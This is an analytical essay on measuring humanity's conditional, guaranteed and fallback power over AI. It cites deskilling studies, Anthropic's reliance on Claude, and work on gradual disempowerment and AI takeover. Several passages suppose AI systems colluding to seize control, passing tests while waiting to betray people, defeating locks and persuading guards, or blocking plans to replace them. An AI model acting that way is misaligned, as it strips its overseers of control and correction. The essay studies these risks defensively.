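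Switching over also takes time. If the town needs three days to free stiff valves and call in extra workers, it has 2 bits over a week but 0 bits over a one-day horizon, however skilled the workers are. A reservoir that holds four days' water would cover the delay, but with only one day's water the taps would run dry before the fallback was ready.

The things people would need to manage without the AI deteriorate at different rates. Valves seize up over several years if nobody turns them, while a plan of the pipes is out of date as soon as someone moves a pipe. An estimate of what people could do without the AI, made in the year it arrived, will usually be too high ten years later, even if nobody has decided to give anything up.

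### Losing one AI or losing all of them

Anyone estimating fallback power has to specify which AI is gone. Suppose the original waterworks, which has hand valves for two settings, could have a rival supplier's AI running the pumps within two days. If the town loses only its present AI, its power falls to 1 bit for two days and then returns to 3 bits. If it loses every AI, its power stays at 1 bit. After a week, its dependence gap is zero for its present supplier and 2 bits for AI in general.

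A rival supplier is valuable protection if the first one goes bankrupt, raises its prices or releases a bad model. It gives the town what Dowding would call a resource, because the town can switch without the first supplier's consent. But 2 of the 3 bits then depend on the second AI's cooperation instead of the first's.

The rival may also be unavailable when the town needs it. If a supplier with a thousand customers fails, all of them will turn to its rivals at the same time, and the rivals may not have enough computers to serve them. Suppliers can also depend on the same infrastructure, so two competing AI companies might both stop working properly if a platform like GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, failed. GitHub recorded about a billion code changes in all of 2025, and by the middle of 2026 it was recording 275 million a week, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds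 itself* (June 2026), which attributes the strain on shared infrastructure to the surge in code production.

People might also want to remove every AI at once, for instance if researchers found the same dangerous flaw in all the leading models. The town could not then switch to a rival AI, and its people could do only the work they can do by hand.

### What removal costs

Bits measure how many outcomes people can bring about, but not what they lose by doing so. Operators working by hand might be able to choose any of the eight settings and still deliver far less water than the AI did. The town may then be unwilling to remove the AI, even if it has the right to do so, a working switch and 3 bits of fallback power.

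Suppose the town produces 100 units of goods and services a month, and 90 of them depend on the AI. Switching it off leaves 10. If the town starts losing 50 units a month to the AI's errors or to a price increase by its supplier, it is still better off keeping the AI. A threat to switch it off is credible only when the loss from keeping it exceeds 90 units. If only 20 units depended on the AI, the threshold would be 20.

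The same arithmetic applies when people suspect a danger. Suppose they fear that the AI will cause a disaster this month, with a loss of 1,000 units, and switching it off for the month would prevent the disaster.

| | AI provides 90 units | AI provides 20 units |
|---|---|---|
| Output with the AI off | 10 | 80 |
| Certain loss that justifies switching it off | More than 90 | More than 20 |
| Chance of the disaster that justifies switching it off | More than 9% | More than 2% |

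At 90 units, a town that thought there was a 5 per cent chance of disaster would leave the AI running. This may be the more serious effect of dependence, because evidence that an AI has become dangerous will probably be weak at first.

A rival AI lowers the threshold for removing one supplier's AI. If another AI could immediately provide 80 of the 90 units, the town would lose only 10 by replacing the first, so the first AI's supplier could not take much more than 10. The threshold for doing without AI altogether would still be 90.

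Time matters here as well. Suppose the town could rebuild its full output in s months, by hiring people or finding a safer system, and that it looks ahead T months. Removal costs 90 units a month for s months, while keeping a harmful AI costs L units a month for the whole period. Removal is better if

$$L\,T > 90\,s \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad L > 90\,\frac{s}{T}$$

If rebuilding takes three months and the town looks ahead ten years, it should remove an AI that makes it lose more than 2.25 units a month. If rebuilding takes two years, the threshold rises to 18 units a month. Recovering quickly can therefore matter more than producing a lot on the first day without the AI.

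But an average over ten years doesn't show whether people can get through the first three months. If the town needs 30 units a month to keep everyone fed and warm, it is 20 short in each month of rebuilding. It can remove the AI without people going hungry or cold only if it has 60 units in store or neighbours who will lend them.

People may not treat removal as a calculation of this kind. They strike, boycott and go to war even when they lose more than they gain, and a town that felt humiliated might switch off its AI at a loss of 40. That makes the threshold less predictable, which probably protects the town a little, but living without the 90 units would be just as hard.

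### Whether using AI erodes skill

Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Clinics already record the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one. Researchers can use this adenoma detection rate to measure how well doctors work with and without AI.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. The clinics then switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The study compares examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

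The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. The physician Robert Wachter told Scientific American that the findings suggest even highly skilled professionals might get worse at their jobs as they come to depend on AI.

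The study was observational, so anything else that changed that winter could also have lowered the rate. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. They could not adjust for what the clinics had not recorded, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37 per cent of patients. They also had no data on how long doctors spent looking, so they could not tell whether busier doctors were hurrying.

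The results with the AI switched on add to the doubt. In the second period, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, less than they had found without AI a few months earlier. AI normally raises the rate, by about 8 percentage points on average in 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Advanced adenomas matter more for cancer, and the number found per examination barely changed.

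If the loss of skill was real, however, the same figures show how dependence can look like a benefit. In the second period, the clinics did 2.9 percentage points better on days with AI than on days without it. But even with the AI on, they did 3.1 points worse than in the first period. A dependence gap can open because the AI adds something or because people have got worse without it, and the size of the gap alone is not enough to tell which. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the gains reported in earlier trials may have come from this loss of skill.

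A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, some done before the doctors had AI, some while they used it, and some after the researchers took it away. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

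| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before. Six of the 13 doctors got worse between the first phase and the last, five got better and two stayed about the same.

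This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with anything from a 24 per cent fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12 per cent rise. The Polish estimate was a 31 per cent fall, on a different measure. On average, the inexperienced doctors did their last phase about 17 months after their first, and what they learned from ordinary practice in between could have hidden a loss. Some of them also did very few examinations in the last phase, in one case only 14.

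Pedersen and colleagues point to a difference in design that might reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was helping them, and another in which doctors became worse at detecting breast cancer when they expected AI support. This attention could return within days once doctors knew the AI was gone for good. Three months also seems too short to forget a skill built up over 28 years.

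People regain fallback power much faster if they have lost only attention, not skill. If a town's operators have only stopped paying attention, the town will recover almost as soon as the AI is gone. If they have forgotten how to work the valves, they need retraining, and if they never learned, they need to be taught from the beginning. A sudden failure is dangerous in all three cases because the operators have to perform well on the first day.

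Some assistance leaves people better off after it ends. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI later did better on measures of quality than doctors who trained without it, though the study was retrospective and included only six doctors. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady after a clinic introduced AI and the best doctors kept improving, though over three years they could have improved for other reasons.

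The evidence that AI erodes skill in medicine is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of it only in the Polish study. The colonoscopy studies do show that researchers can easily measure fallback skill by recording how people perform on days without the AI. An organisation that never has such days cannot know how much skill its people have left.

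### How much one company already relies on AI

Few organisations have published detailed figures on their reliance on AI, but Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

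These figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product they describe. The company notes that its method for attributing lines to Claude has gaps and that the remaining lines include code other software generated automatically, so Claude's true share may be higher than 80 per cent. It also says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and ignores their quality.

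The share of code that an AI writes is also a poor measure of dependence, because if Claude disappeared tomorrow, the engineers could write code themselves, as they did in 2024. A survey from March 2026 gives a better estimate of what they would lose. Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Taken literally, this means AI provides 75 of every 100 units of their output, not far short of the imaginary town's 90. Anthropic believes the real effect was somewhat smaller. If AI only doubled their output, it would provide 50 units.

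Returning to its 2024 methods would also not put Anthropic back in its 2024 position, because its engineers would now be responsible for a great deal of code that no person wrote. Opinions at Anthropic differ, but many staff think Claude's code is now about as good as human code, including in being clear enough for another engineer to build on. The engineers would still have to read it first. Claude also reviews proposed changes for bugs, so without it Anthropic would lose a check on new code as well as much of the labour. Anthropic calculated that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

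One employee said they had written no code themselves for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks for no obvious reason, and added, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Neither comment shows what these people could do without Claude. Having a few teams work without it for a week would be more informative than the comments or the 80 per cent figure.

Anthropic's staff still choose goals and judge which results to trust themselves, and the company still sees large gaps between Claude and people in these areas. Without Claude, the company would therefore probably be most capable of deciding what to do and least capable of doing it quickly.

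Competition makes giving up AI even more damaging, because a company that did so while its rivals kept it would lose its competitive position as well as its output. If every company gave up AI together, each would still lose output but would not fall behind the others. Anthropic makes a similar point about pausing AI development. It expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but warns that a pause by one company alone would mostly change which company leads.

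### When institutions stop needing people

People also have power when institutions depend on them. A government needs taxes, soldiers and officials, and a company needs workers and customers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this dependence is a large part of why governments and economies have served people as well as they have, and that AI could remove it.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people keep institutions roughly in line with their wishes. People do it deliberately when they vote, go on strike or boycott a company. They also do it without trying, because institutions need them, and this influence is easy to overlook because nobody has lived in a society without it. States that wanted productive workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police,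 and those people can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", whose governments live on income such as oil revenue and can be less attentive to their citizens because they hardly tax them.

About 60 per cent of the United States' economic output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of that output. Companies make what people want largely because people have wages to spend. Culture has also depended on people, which has limited the damage it can do. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, but one that AI systems spread among themselves would not need living followers.

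Suppose a government takes its revenue from a town where people produce 90 of every 100 units and AI produces 10. A general strike would cut the tax base by 90 units, so the government has to listen to the strikers. Once AI produces 90 units, the same strike would cut the tax base by only 10, and the government could more easily ignore it. The shift also makes the AI harder to remove, because switching it off would now cut the town's output by 90 units instead of 10.

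People's fallback power could shrink even if no AI rebels. Each system might do exactly what its owner asks while competition pushes companies and governments to replace people with something cheaper and faster. Kulveit and colleagues add that people will stop learning skills they expect AI to take over, and firms will stop teaching them. Fallback power could then shrink before the AI that replaces those skills exists.

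They also argue that a remedy in one area can weaken people in another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people won't starve, but they will depend on a state that no longer depends on them. They could still have the vote, but little else to bargain with.

The historical part of this argument is plausible but hard to test. Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, so a government that does not need its citizens' taxes does not always neglect them. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Neither case is close to the one that worries Kulveit and colleagues, since Norway still needs Norwegian workers and pensioners live among workers who expect to retire. Still, both suggest that deliberate controls such as elections can last for some time after people become less needed.

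In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, a critic first objects that people who lose their wages may still own capital, which AI could invest for them. If AI systems cannot own property, all income goes to human owners, and if they can, governments can tax them. The critic expects wealth to become very concentrated, but in human hands.

The critic makes a similar case about the state. A handful of people run the leading countries and AI companies, and truthful AI advisers would warn them if they were about to lose control. With so few people to coordinate and so much at stake, they should be able to agree on limits. The critic guesses that *all* people losing power while AI is technically under control is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

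These objections are strong against the claim that everyone would lose power. But if a few owners and officials keep control, a resident of the town with no capital has still lost the ability to strike and gained nothing in its place. The critic accepts this, and finds the argument much more convincing as an explanation of how ordinary people could lose power without anyone trying to seize it.

Owning capital is also weaker protection than being able to work. A worker who loses her savings can earn more money if employers need her labour, but someone who lives entirely on investments depends on the state to enforce her ownership and, in the critic's version, on an AI to manage the money honestly. The critic acknowledges that the plan assumes no sabotage by misaligned AI. The income is therefore conditional power, and people who could no longer earn wages would have little to fall back on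 if that AI failed them.

The critic also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI might get them more of what they want than they could themselves. That could easily be true while the AI works as intended. But the gains won't help if the AI stops working, unless people have used some of them to keep valves, manuals and trained staff.

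The last objection is that people can wait. A gradual loss of power gives them time to see what is going wrong, and later they will understand the problem better and have more capable AI to help them. The argument works as long as people lose no more by acting later than by acting now. The town loses 20 units a month if it acts while the AI provides 20, and 90 a month if it waits until the AI provides 90. Waiting is much safer for a town that maintains its hand valves and keeps its operators in practice, because it can put off the decision without eventually losing more than it can bear.

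## Which measure should decide whether humanity keeps power

Even people who can wait must eventually decide which kind of power they want to keep, because the arrangement that gives them the most conditional power may leave them with no guaranteed or fallback power. The choice of measure depends partly on what people lose when they are disempowered, and they can lose several different things.

### Three kinds of disempowerment

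Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. Domination means AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means people lose the means to build a good life, such as food, shelter and friendships. Disenfranchisement means humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation, whether it had exercised that influence through democracy or one dictator's whims.

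People can suffer one of these without the others. Bales imagines that humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources and lives well, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. Nobody is incapacitated, but humanity has no say in most of what happens.

Guaranteed power is the best of the three measures for detecting domination, because dominated people may have plenty of options until someone withdraws them. But it detects only the capacity to interfere, and Bales also asks whether that capacity is legitimate. He borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Allen, in which an honourable basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players have no guaranteed power over their positions while they stay on the team. But they agreed to the arrangement and benefit from it, so Bales does not count them as disempowered.

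Incapacitation lowers conditional power when it happens, provided the list of outcomes includes things like having enough to eat. Fallback power can give an earlier warning, because it shows whether people would be incapacitated if the AI stopped working.

Whether humanity counts as disenfranchised depends more on which outcomes are included than on which measure of power is used. In the galaxy example, people have much conditional power over life on Earth and none over the rest of the galaxy, so anyone assessing only daily life would find nothing wrong. The assessment would also have to treat humanity as a single agent, because an individual voter has never had much influence over civilisation.

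All three measures can miss a change in what people want. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with AI assistants, describes someone who is unconsciously pressured into believing that economic needs should override environmental protection, or the reverse. An AI that substitutes its own value judgments for the user's can disempower the user this way even if it means well. The user may keep the same abilities, so the number of bits may not change.

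Bales shows that people need not lose power when AI systems gain it, because power *over* people differs from power *to* do things. Illegitimate power over people always disempowers them, but AI systems could gain power to do things without anyone else losing any. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, may become rich while everyone else becomes healthier. The usual reason to expect AI systems to seek power is that money and other resources help with almost any goal, which is a reason to seek power to do things.

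People would end up worse off only if further conditions held. AI systems might take control of people to use their labour or prevent their resistance, but only if the systems were strong enough to overpower people, though not so strong that they had nothing to gain or fear from them, and if force worked better than trade. AI systems might also take so many resources that people could not live well, which is plausible mainly if their goals cover such vast scales and long periods that they never have enough. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require AI systems to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative.

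This conclusion is about what AI systems would do. Bales accepts that systems that controlled armies and economies would probably dominate people in Pettit's sense, even if they never used that control. Guaranteed power could therefore fall to zero well before any of the radical outcomes, and need not lead to them.

### Four futures

Suppose a country could take any of 32 courses over the next fifty years, each a different combination of laws, industries and ways of life. The following futures are invented, and so are their numbers:

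1. A benevolent AI steward runs the country, and nobody can remove it. It lets people choose among 16 courses and blocks the others because it considers them harmful. It has kept a few old skills alive, so people could manage two courses if it broke down.
2. An obedient AI will carry out any of the 32 courses. People have forgotten how to do anything without it, so if it disappeared, the country would have only one course left.
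3. People use AI modestly. It helps them to reach eight courses, and they have kept enough staff, equipment and physical control to manage four of these without it or against it.
4. Three independent AI systems check one another. When all three cooperate, people can choose among 16 courses. If one turns against people, the other two can stop it and still offer eight. Any two together could overpower everyone else. If all three disappeared, people could manage two courses.

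In bits, human power in each future is as follows:

| Future | Conditional | Guaranteed | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent steward | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Obedient AI, no fallback | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Modest use, strong fallback | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Three AI systems | 4 | 3 if no two turn against people, otherwise 0 | 1 |

By conditional power, the obedient AI comes first and modest use comes last; by fallback power, they swap places. By guaranteed power, either the three systems or modest use comes first, depending on whether two of the systems might turn against people.

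Guaranteed power also ranks the steward and the obedient AI equally, which seems wrong. People can tell the obedient AI to stop, and they expect it to comply. This gives them 1 bit of conditional power over whether it stays in charge, whereas people under the steward have none.

A defender of the steward could reply that living under it need not feel like being ruled. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a superintelligence could leave people alone even if they had permanently lost power to it. It compares this with physics, whose laws people always obey without being coerced. But the laws of physics don't change in response to people's plans, whereas a steward could notice a plan to replace it and change the rules before anyone carried out the plan.

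### Whether the three systems would act together

The fourth future is attractive only if the systems are unlikely to turn against people together. Suppose each has a 10 per cent chance of turning against people at some point in the fifty years. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least two do so is

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

or 2.8 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single system. If half of each system's risk comes from a flaw that all three share, the figure rises to about 5.8 per cent. If all of it does, three systems are no safer than one.

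The systems could also agree to seize control together, even without a common flaw. Bales describes a coalition of AI systems with modest goals, whose members sign a binding contract to take control and use it to advance every member's goals. None of them needs to have ruling the world as a goal, if joining is the easiest way to achieve the goals it does have. He adds that this assumes a lot about the systems' strength and ability to coordinate.

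According to Bales, whether AI systems would ally with one another or with people depends on whether the systems can reason well enough to cooperate, what people can offer them, and whether they can make more reliable agreements with each other than with people. People have some influence over what they can offer, and they become less useful allies if they let their skills and resources disappear. The guarantee in the fourth future may therefore depend on fallback power. Bales also mentions a more hopeful possibility, in which AI systems that care about people build institutions to restrain the others.

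### The case for relying on aligned AI

If AI systems are reliably aligned, meaning that they do what people want, conditional power may be enough. If there is only a 1 per cent chance that the AI turns against people, the obedient AI gives them 4.95 bits on average, while modest use gives them 2.99. People who insisted on a guarantee would give up a large and likely gain to avoid an unlikely loss.

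This still leaves the danger from other people's AI systems, which might not be aligned. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) describes a condition under which people could compete with them. The condition is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the distant future, a group of people of similar size could use an equivalent one to gain similar "flexible influence". Flexible influence means resources that people can use for whatever they later decide they want.

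The name comes from a proof about certain games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no winning strategy.

Applied to AI, the assumption implies that if people and their aligned AI systems start with 90 per cent of the world's resources, they should end up with about 90 per cent of the influence. Suppose one company tells its AI to become as powerful as possible, and another tells its AI to do the same but leave the staff in control of whatever it gains. The second AI can copy almost everything the first one does, because its staff don't have to decide how to use those gains until the competition is over. People with a superintelligence working for them would therefore not need to outwit a rival one themselves.

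Christiano offers this as an assumption to use in arguments, and the discussion below his essay lists several ways it could fail. He worries that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail* points out that it is easier to build AI systems and institutions for goals that are easy to check. For example, it is easier to count the factories an AI has built than to test whether it has helped people flourish. The proof also requires a contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss, but in the real world an AI that cared less about destruction than people do could gain by threatening it.

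Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, sees a conflict between competing well and staying under human control. Dai argues that an AI that goes along with its user's mistakes will do worse than one that ignores them, and that unaligned AI systems will exploit those mistakes. Christiano replies that the user can give a broad instruction, such as to make money and keep the user in control of the company and its profits. This answers much of the objection, because the AI can then plan far better than its user could, but it also makes the user more dependent on the AI. Christiano notes that users may not be able to tell whether they are in control, so they would have to rely on the AI for that too.

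This strategy guarantees power only in a limited sense. The guarantee covers a set of AI behaviours that includes anything other people's AI systems might do but excludes betrayal by one's own, so it is only as good as the evidence for excluding that betrayal.

### The case for a guarantee

The best argument for guaranteed power is that it does not depend on anyone's estimate of how likely betrayal is, so its supporters do not have to claim that betrayal is likely. The 1 per cent in the comparison above would have to come from tests and from the AI's record, and an AI could pass the tests and behave well while waiting for a better opportunity to betray people. If the true figure were 30 per cent, people in the modest future would still have their 2 bits, but relying on the obedient AI would have been a terrible mistake.

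The comparison also treats a lost bit like any other quantity that people can average. But people who have lost all their power cannot regain it in the next good year. If their power is guaranteed, people can correct other mistakes, including those about alignment.

Oberman also gives a moral reason for measuring people's power against the worst the AI could do. He describes this measure as a normative commitment and links it to Pettit's view of freedom. On this view, even a correct estimate of 1 per cent would not settle the matter, because people would still depend on the AI's permission. Someone who rejects Pettit's view can still accept the argument from uncertainty, which seems to me stronger.

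### Whether peaceful disempowerment is bad

Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, thinks people could lose most of their power without anything bad happening. Commenting on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, he objected that the word "disempowerment" covers two very different futures. In one, people receive less than 1 per cent of the world's income but have a high standard of living, and AI systems generally treat them well. In the other, they are permanently poor and oppressed. He thinks the first is acceptable and more or less what will happen by default, while the second would be much worse but is less likely.

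If the world economy became a thousand times larger, a 1 per cent share would still be worth ten times today's entire world economy. Barnett expects people to live on investments, welfare, charity, their families, or jobs in which customers prefer a human. He objects to AI systems taking power by force, but if they acquire legal rights and gain influence through trade and employment, he thinks the result would probably be good or at least neutral. He also expects faster progress in AI to produce medical advances that could save billions of lives.

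The moral side of this view is more persuasive when we compare humanity to 18th-century aristocrats, who might have kept their position for a few more decades by holding back industry. Many of them gained more from industrialisation than they would have by stopping it, and few people now regret their loss of power. If AI systems come to deserve moral consideration, people who insist on controlling them might look like those aristocrats. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whose work Chin and colleagues discuss, similarly argues that self-control is usually good but control over others can amount to slavery.

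Heitzig and Potham say that their own objective could widen the gap in power between people and AI systems, but that it is debatable whether this is a problem if people's power also grows.

Barnett is right that a falling share of power does not show that people are worse off. His argument also exposes a weakness in empowerment as a measure of welfare, because it measures how many options people have, not how good they are. But "treated well" describes how the AI systems behave, so the pleasant future is evidence about conditional power only, not guaranteed power. If AI systems also enforced the laws that protect people's investments, the pleasant future could turn into the second one, because people could lose their income and be unable to do anything about it.

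The aristocrats also gave up power to other human beings, whose needs were familiar and whom they could understand. Nobody yet knows whether the AI systems that would inherit human power will have interests, or what those would be. Bales notes that even if these systems deserved a large say, it would not follow that people should create them. Once a society contained many AI systems with moral status, it might be just for them to outvote people, but people who are still deciding whether to build such systems can reasonably prefer to avoid that situation.

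A guarantee can also exist without control over an AI. The lock at the waterworks prevents the AI from undoing what the operators do by hand, but it does not give them the AI's labour or let them rewrite its aims. Chin and her co-authors look for ways humanity could keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI. Such a guarantee would be compatible with respecting AI systems that turned out to deserve respect.

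### When the guarantee is zero everywhere

If an AI is vastly more capable than people, it may be able to defeat every lock, persuade every guard and find every hidden switch. It could then leave people with no power in any of the four futures. Guaranteed power would be zero in all of them, so this measure could not help anyone choose among them.

The measure can still be useful, because people may be able to choose whether such an AI exists. Before they build it, they may have 2 or 3 bits of guaranteed power, and building it would reduce this to zero, so by this measure not building it is clearly better. The measure cannot help people who already live with such an AI, or who cannot prevent others from building one.

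People could leave some behaviours out of the set, but if they exclude betrayal because they believe the AI is kind, the result is still conditional power. Bales suggests that even a selfish AI might leave the Earth alone if people had weapons destructive enough to make conquest not worth the damage, and could still use them after being attacked. People could then exclude conquest by relying on the AI's self-interest rather than its goodwill, but the weapons would not deter an AI that did not care about its losses.

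Guaranteed power can also fall by degrees. In Oberman's model, an AI can only give advice. If a person would do something worthwhile every day when left alone, but follows the AI's advice on 80 per cent of days, the worst possible AI can spoil only those days. The person is still guaranteed 20 per cent of the original value. The guarantee reaches zero only when the person always follows the advice. People could therefore compare futures by how much humans rely on AI in each, at least while AI systems cannot act without them. A very persuasive AI might make this comparison useless as well, by getting everyone to rely on it completely.

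### What a guarantee costs

In the four futures, people who choose modest use over the obedient AI give up 24 of the 32 courses open to them. One of those 24 might include a cure for a common cancer. If so, a patient could die of that cancer because the country kept its hospitals independent of AI for the sake of a guarantee that perhaps nobody needed.

Oberman finds similar drawbacks in the safeguards he studies. A limit on how much an AI can influence someone also restricts its good advice. Regularly wiping the AI's memory prevents it from gradually making a person reliant on it, but also removes the continuity that makes a long-term adviser useful.

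How much people give up for a guarantee, however, depends heavily on how they obtain it. At the waterworks, the lock raised guaranteed power without lowering conditional power, so the town paid only for the lock and the upkeep of its valves. People give up much more when they have to approve each decision and the AI works thousands of times faster than they can. A country should therefore look first for guarantees that require little sacrifice. It can adopt many of these without settling whether the others are worth having.

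### Ways of combining the measures

The simplest response to the disagreement is to report all three measures, because a single figure can hide a loss that is offset by a gain. Oberman's index of disempowerment gives credit for a benevolent AI, equal to the difference between what people get with the actual AI and what they could guarantee against the worst one. The person in the example who follows advice on 80 per cent of days loses 80 per cent of the guarantee. If the AI always recommends what the person would have done anyway, the credit is also 80 per cent, and the index is zero. The person is no worse off but now depends on the AI for most of what they have, and readers can see this only if the loss and the credit are reported separately.

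But three numbers do not make a decision. One way to reach one is to add guaranteed power to conditional power, with a weight w:

$$\text{score} = E_{\text{cond}} + w\,E_{\text{guar}}$$

Modest use scores 3 + 2w and the obedient AI scores 5, so modest use scores higher if w is above 1. But a weighted sum is flawed, because a large enough benefit always makes up for having no guarantee. At w = 2, modest use scores 7, so an obedient AI that offered 8 bits of conditional power would score higher.

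Setting a minimum avoids this. People rule out every future in which guaranteed power is too low, and choose the one with the most conditional power from the rest. The result depends on the minimum and on whether two of the three AI systems might turn against people:

| Minimum guaranteed power | Choice if no two systems turn | Choice if two might turn |
|---|---|---|
| None | Obedient AI | Obedient AI |
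| 1 or 2 bits | Three AI systems | Modest use |
| 3 bits | Three AI systems | No future qualifies |

With a minimum of 1 or 2 bits, the decision depends on whether the systems would join forces. That is useful to know because researchers can study how similar the systems are and whether they can make agreements with one another. With a minimum of 3 bits, a country that fears collusion has no acceptable option. A minimum that is too strict therefore has the same problem as a guarantee of zero everywhere.

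A minimum in bits also doesn't specify which outcomes people keep, since two bits could mean a choice among four flags. The minimum should therefore name particular powers, such as stopping the AI, keeping everyone fed without it, and changing the rules it operates under. Keeping everyone fed without the AI is a form of fallback power, so this minimum would also exclude an obedient AI that nobody could live without.

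Of these methods, I think the minimum is the most defensible, because it lets people enjoy most of what AI offers without letting those benefits make up for losing the few powers they would need if they had misjudged it. Its disadvantage is that it treats a future just below the line as unacceptable, however good that future is. Supporters of conditional power could fairly object that billions of people might have to forgo cures for the sake of one bit. This objection is weaker if the minimum covers few powers and its guarantees require little sacrifice, and weaker still if the minimum is temporary.

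### Before an irreversible handover

Guaranteed power might matter most while people are still finding out whether they can trust AI. If they then permanently handed power to a trustworthy system, they might no longer need a guarantee.

Suppose that a permanent handover is worth 100 if the AI is trustworthy and 0 if it is not, and that refusing for ever is worth 60. People can also wait ten years, which costs 5, and test the AI before deciding. The tests catch an untrustworthy AI four times in five and never reject a trustworthy one. If q is the chance that the AI is untrustworthy, the values are

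$$\text{hand over now} = 100(1-q) \qquad \text{wait and test} = 100(1-q) + 48q - 5$$

Waiting is the best choice when q is between about 10 and 67 per cent. Below that range, people lose more from the delay than they gain from the tests, and above it they should refuse outright. If the tests catch only one untrustworthy AI in five, waiting is never the best choice, because people learn too little to justify the delay.

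The guarantee is therefore most valuable when people use the time to learn something. They must also still be able to refuse at the end. If the AI could take over in the fourth year, the calculation would not apply, because it assumes that people who discover the AI is untrustworthy can still choose the future worth 60.

A handover need not end the benefit, because it can be reversible. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent disempowerment as the loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's course and any realistic way of restoring it. Delegation alone does not meet this definition, because people may still have effective rights to decide, replacements for the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A country could delegate most of its government to AI and keep all of these, though it would have to maintain them as the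 town maintains its valves.

People may want to revise the arrangement even if the AI proves trustworthy. Their grandchildren might have different values, or might want to make their own mistakes. A permanent handover takes that choice away from everyone born later, and no test of the AI can show whether they would have agreed to it.

The handover may also not happen on a single day. If people gradually lose their skills and bargaining power, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, a country that never voted to give up power could become unable to take it back. Its conditional power might rise every year while this happened. The country would notice in time only if it kept measuring guaranteed and fallback power against its original list of outcomes.
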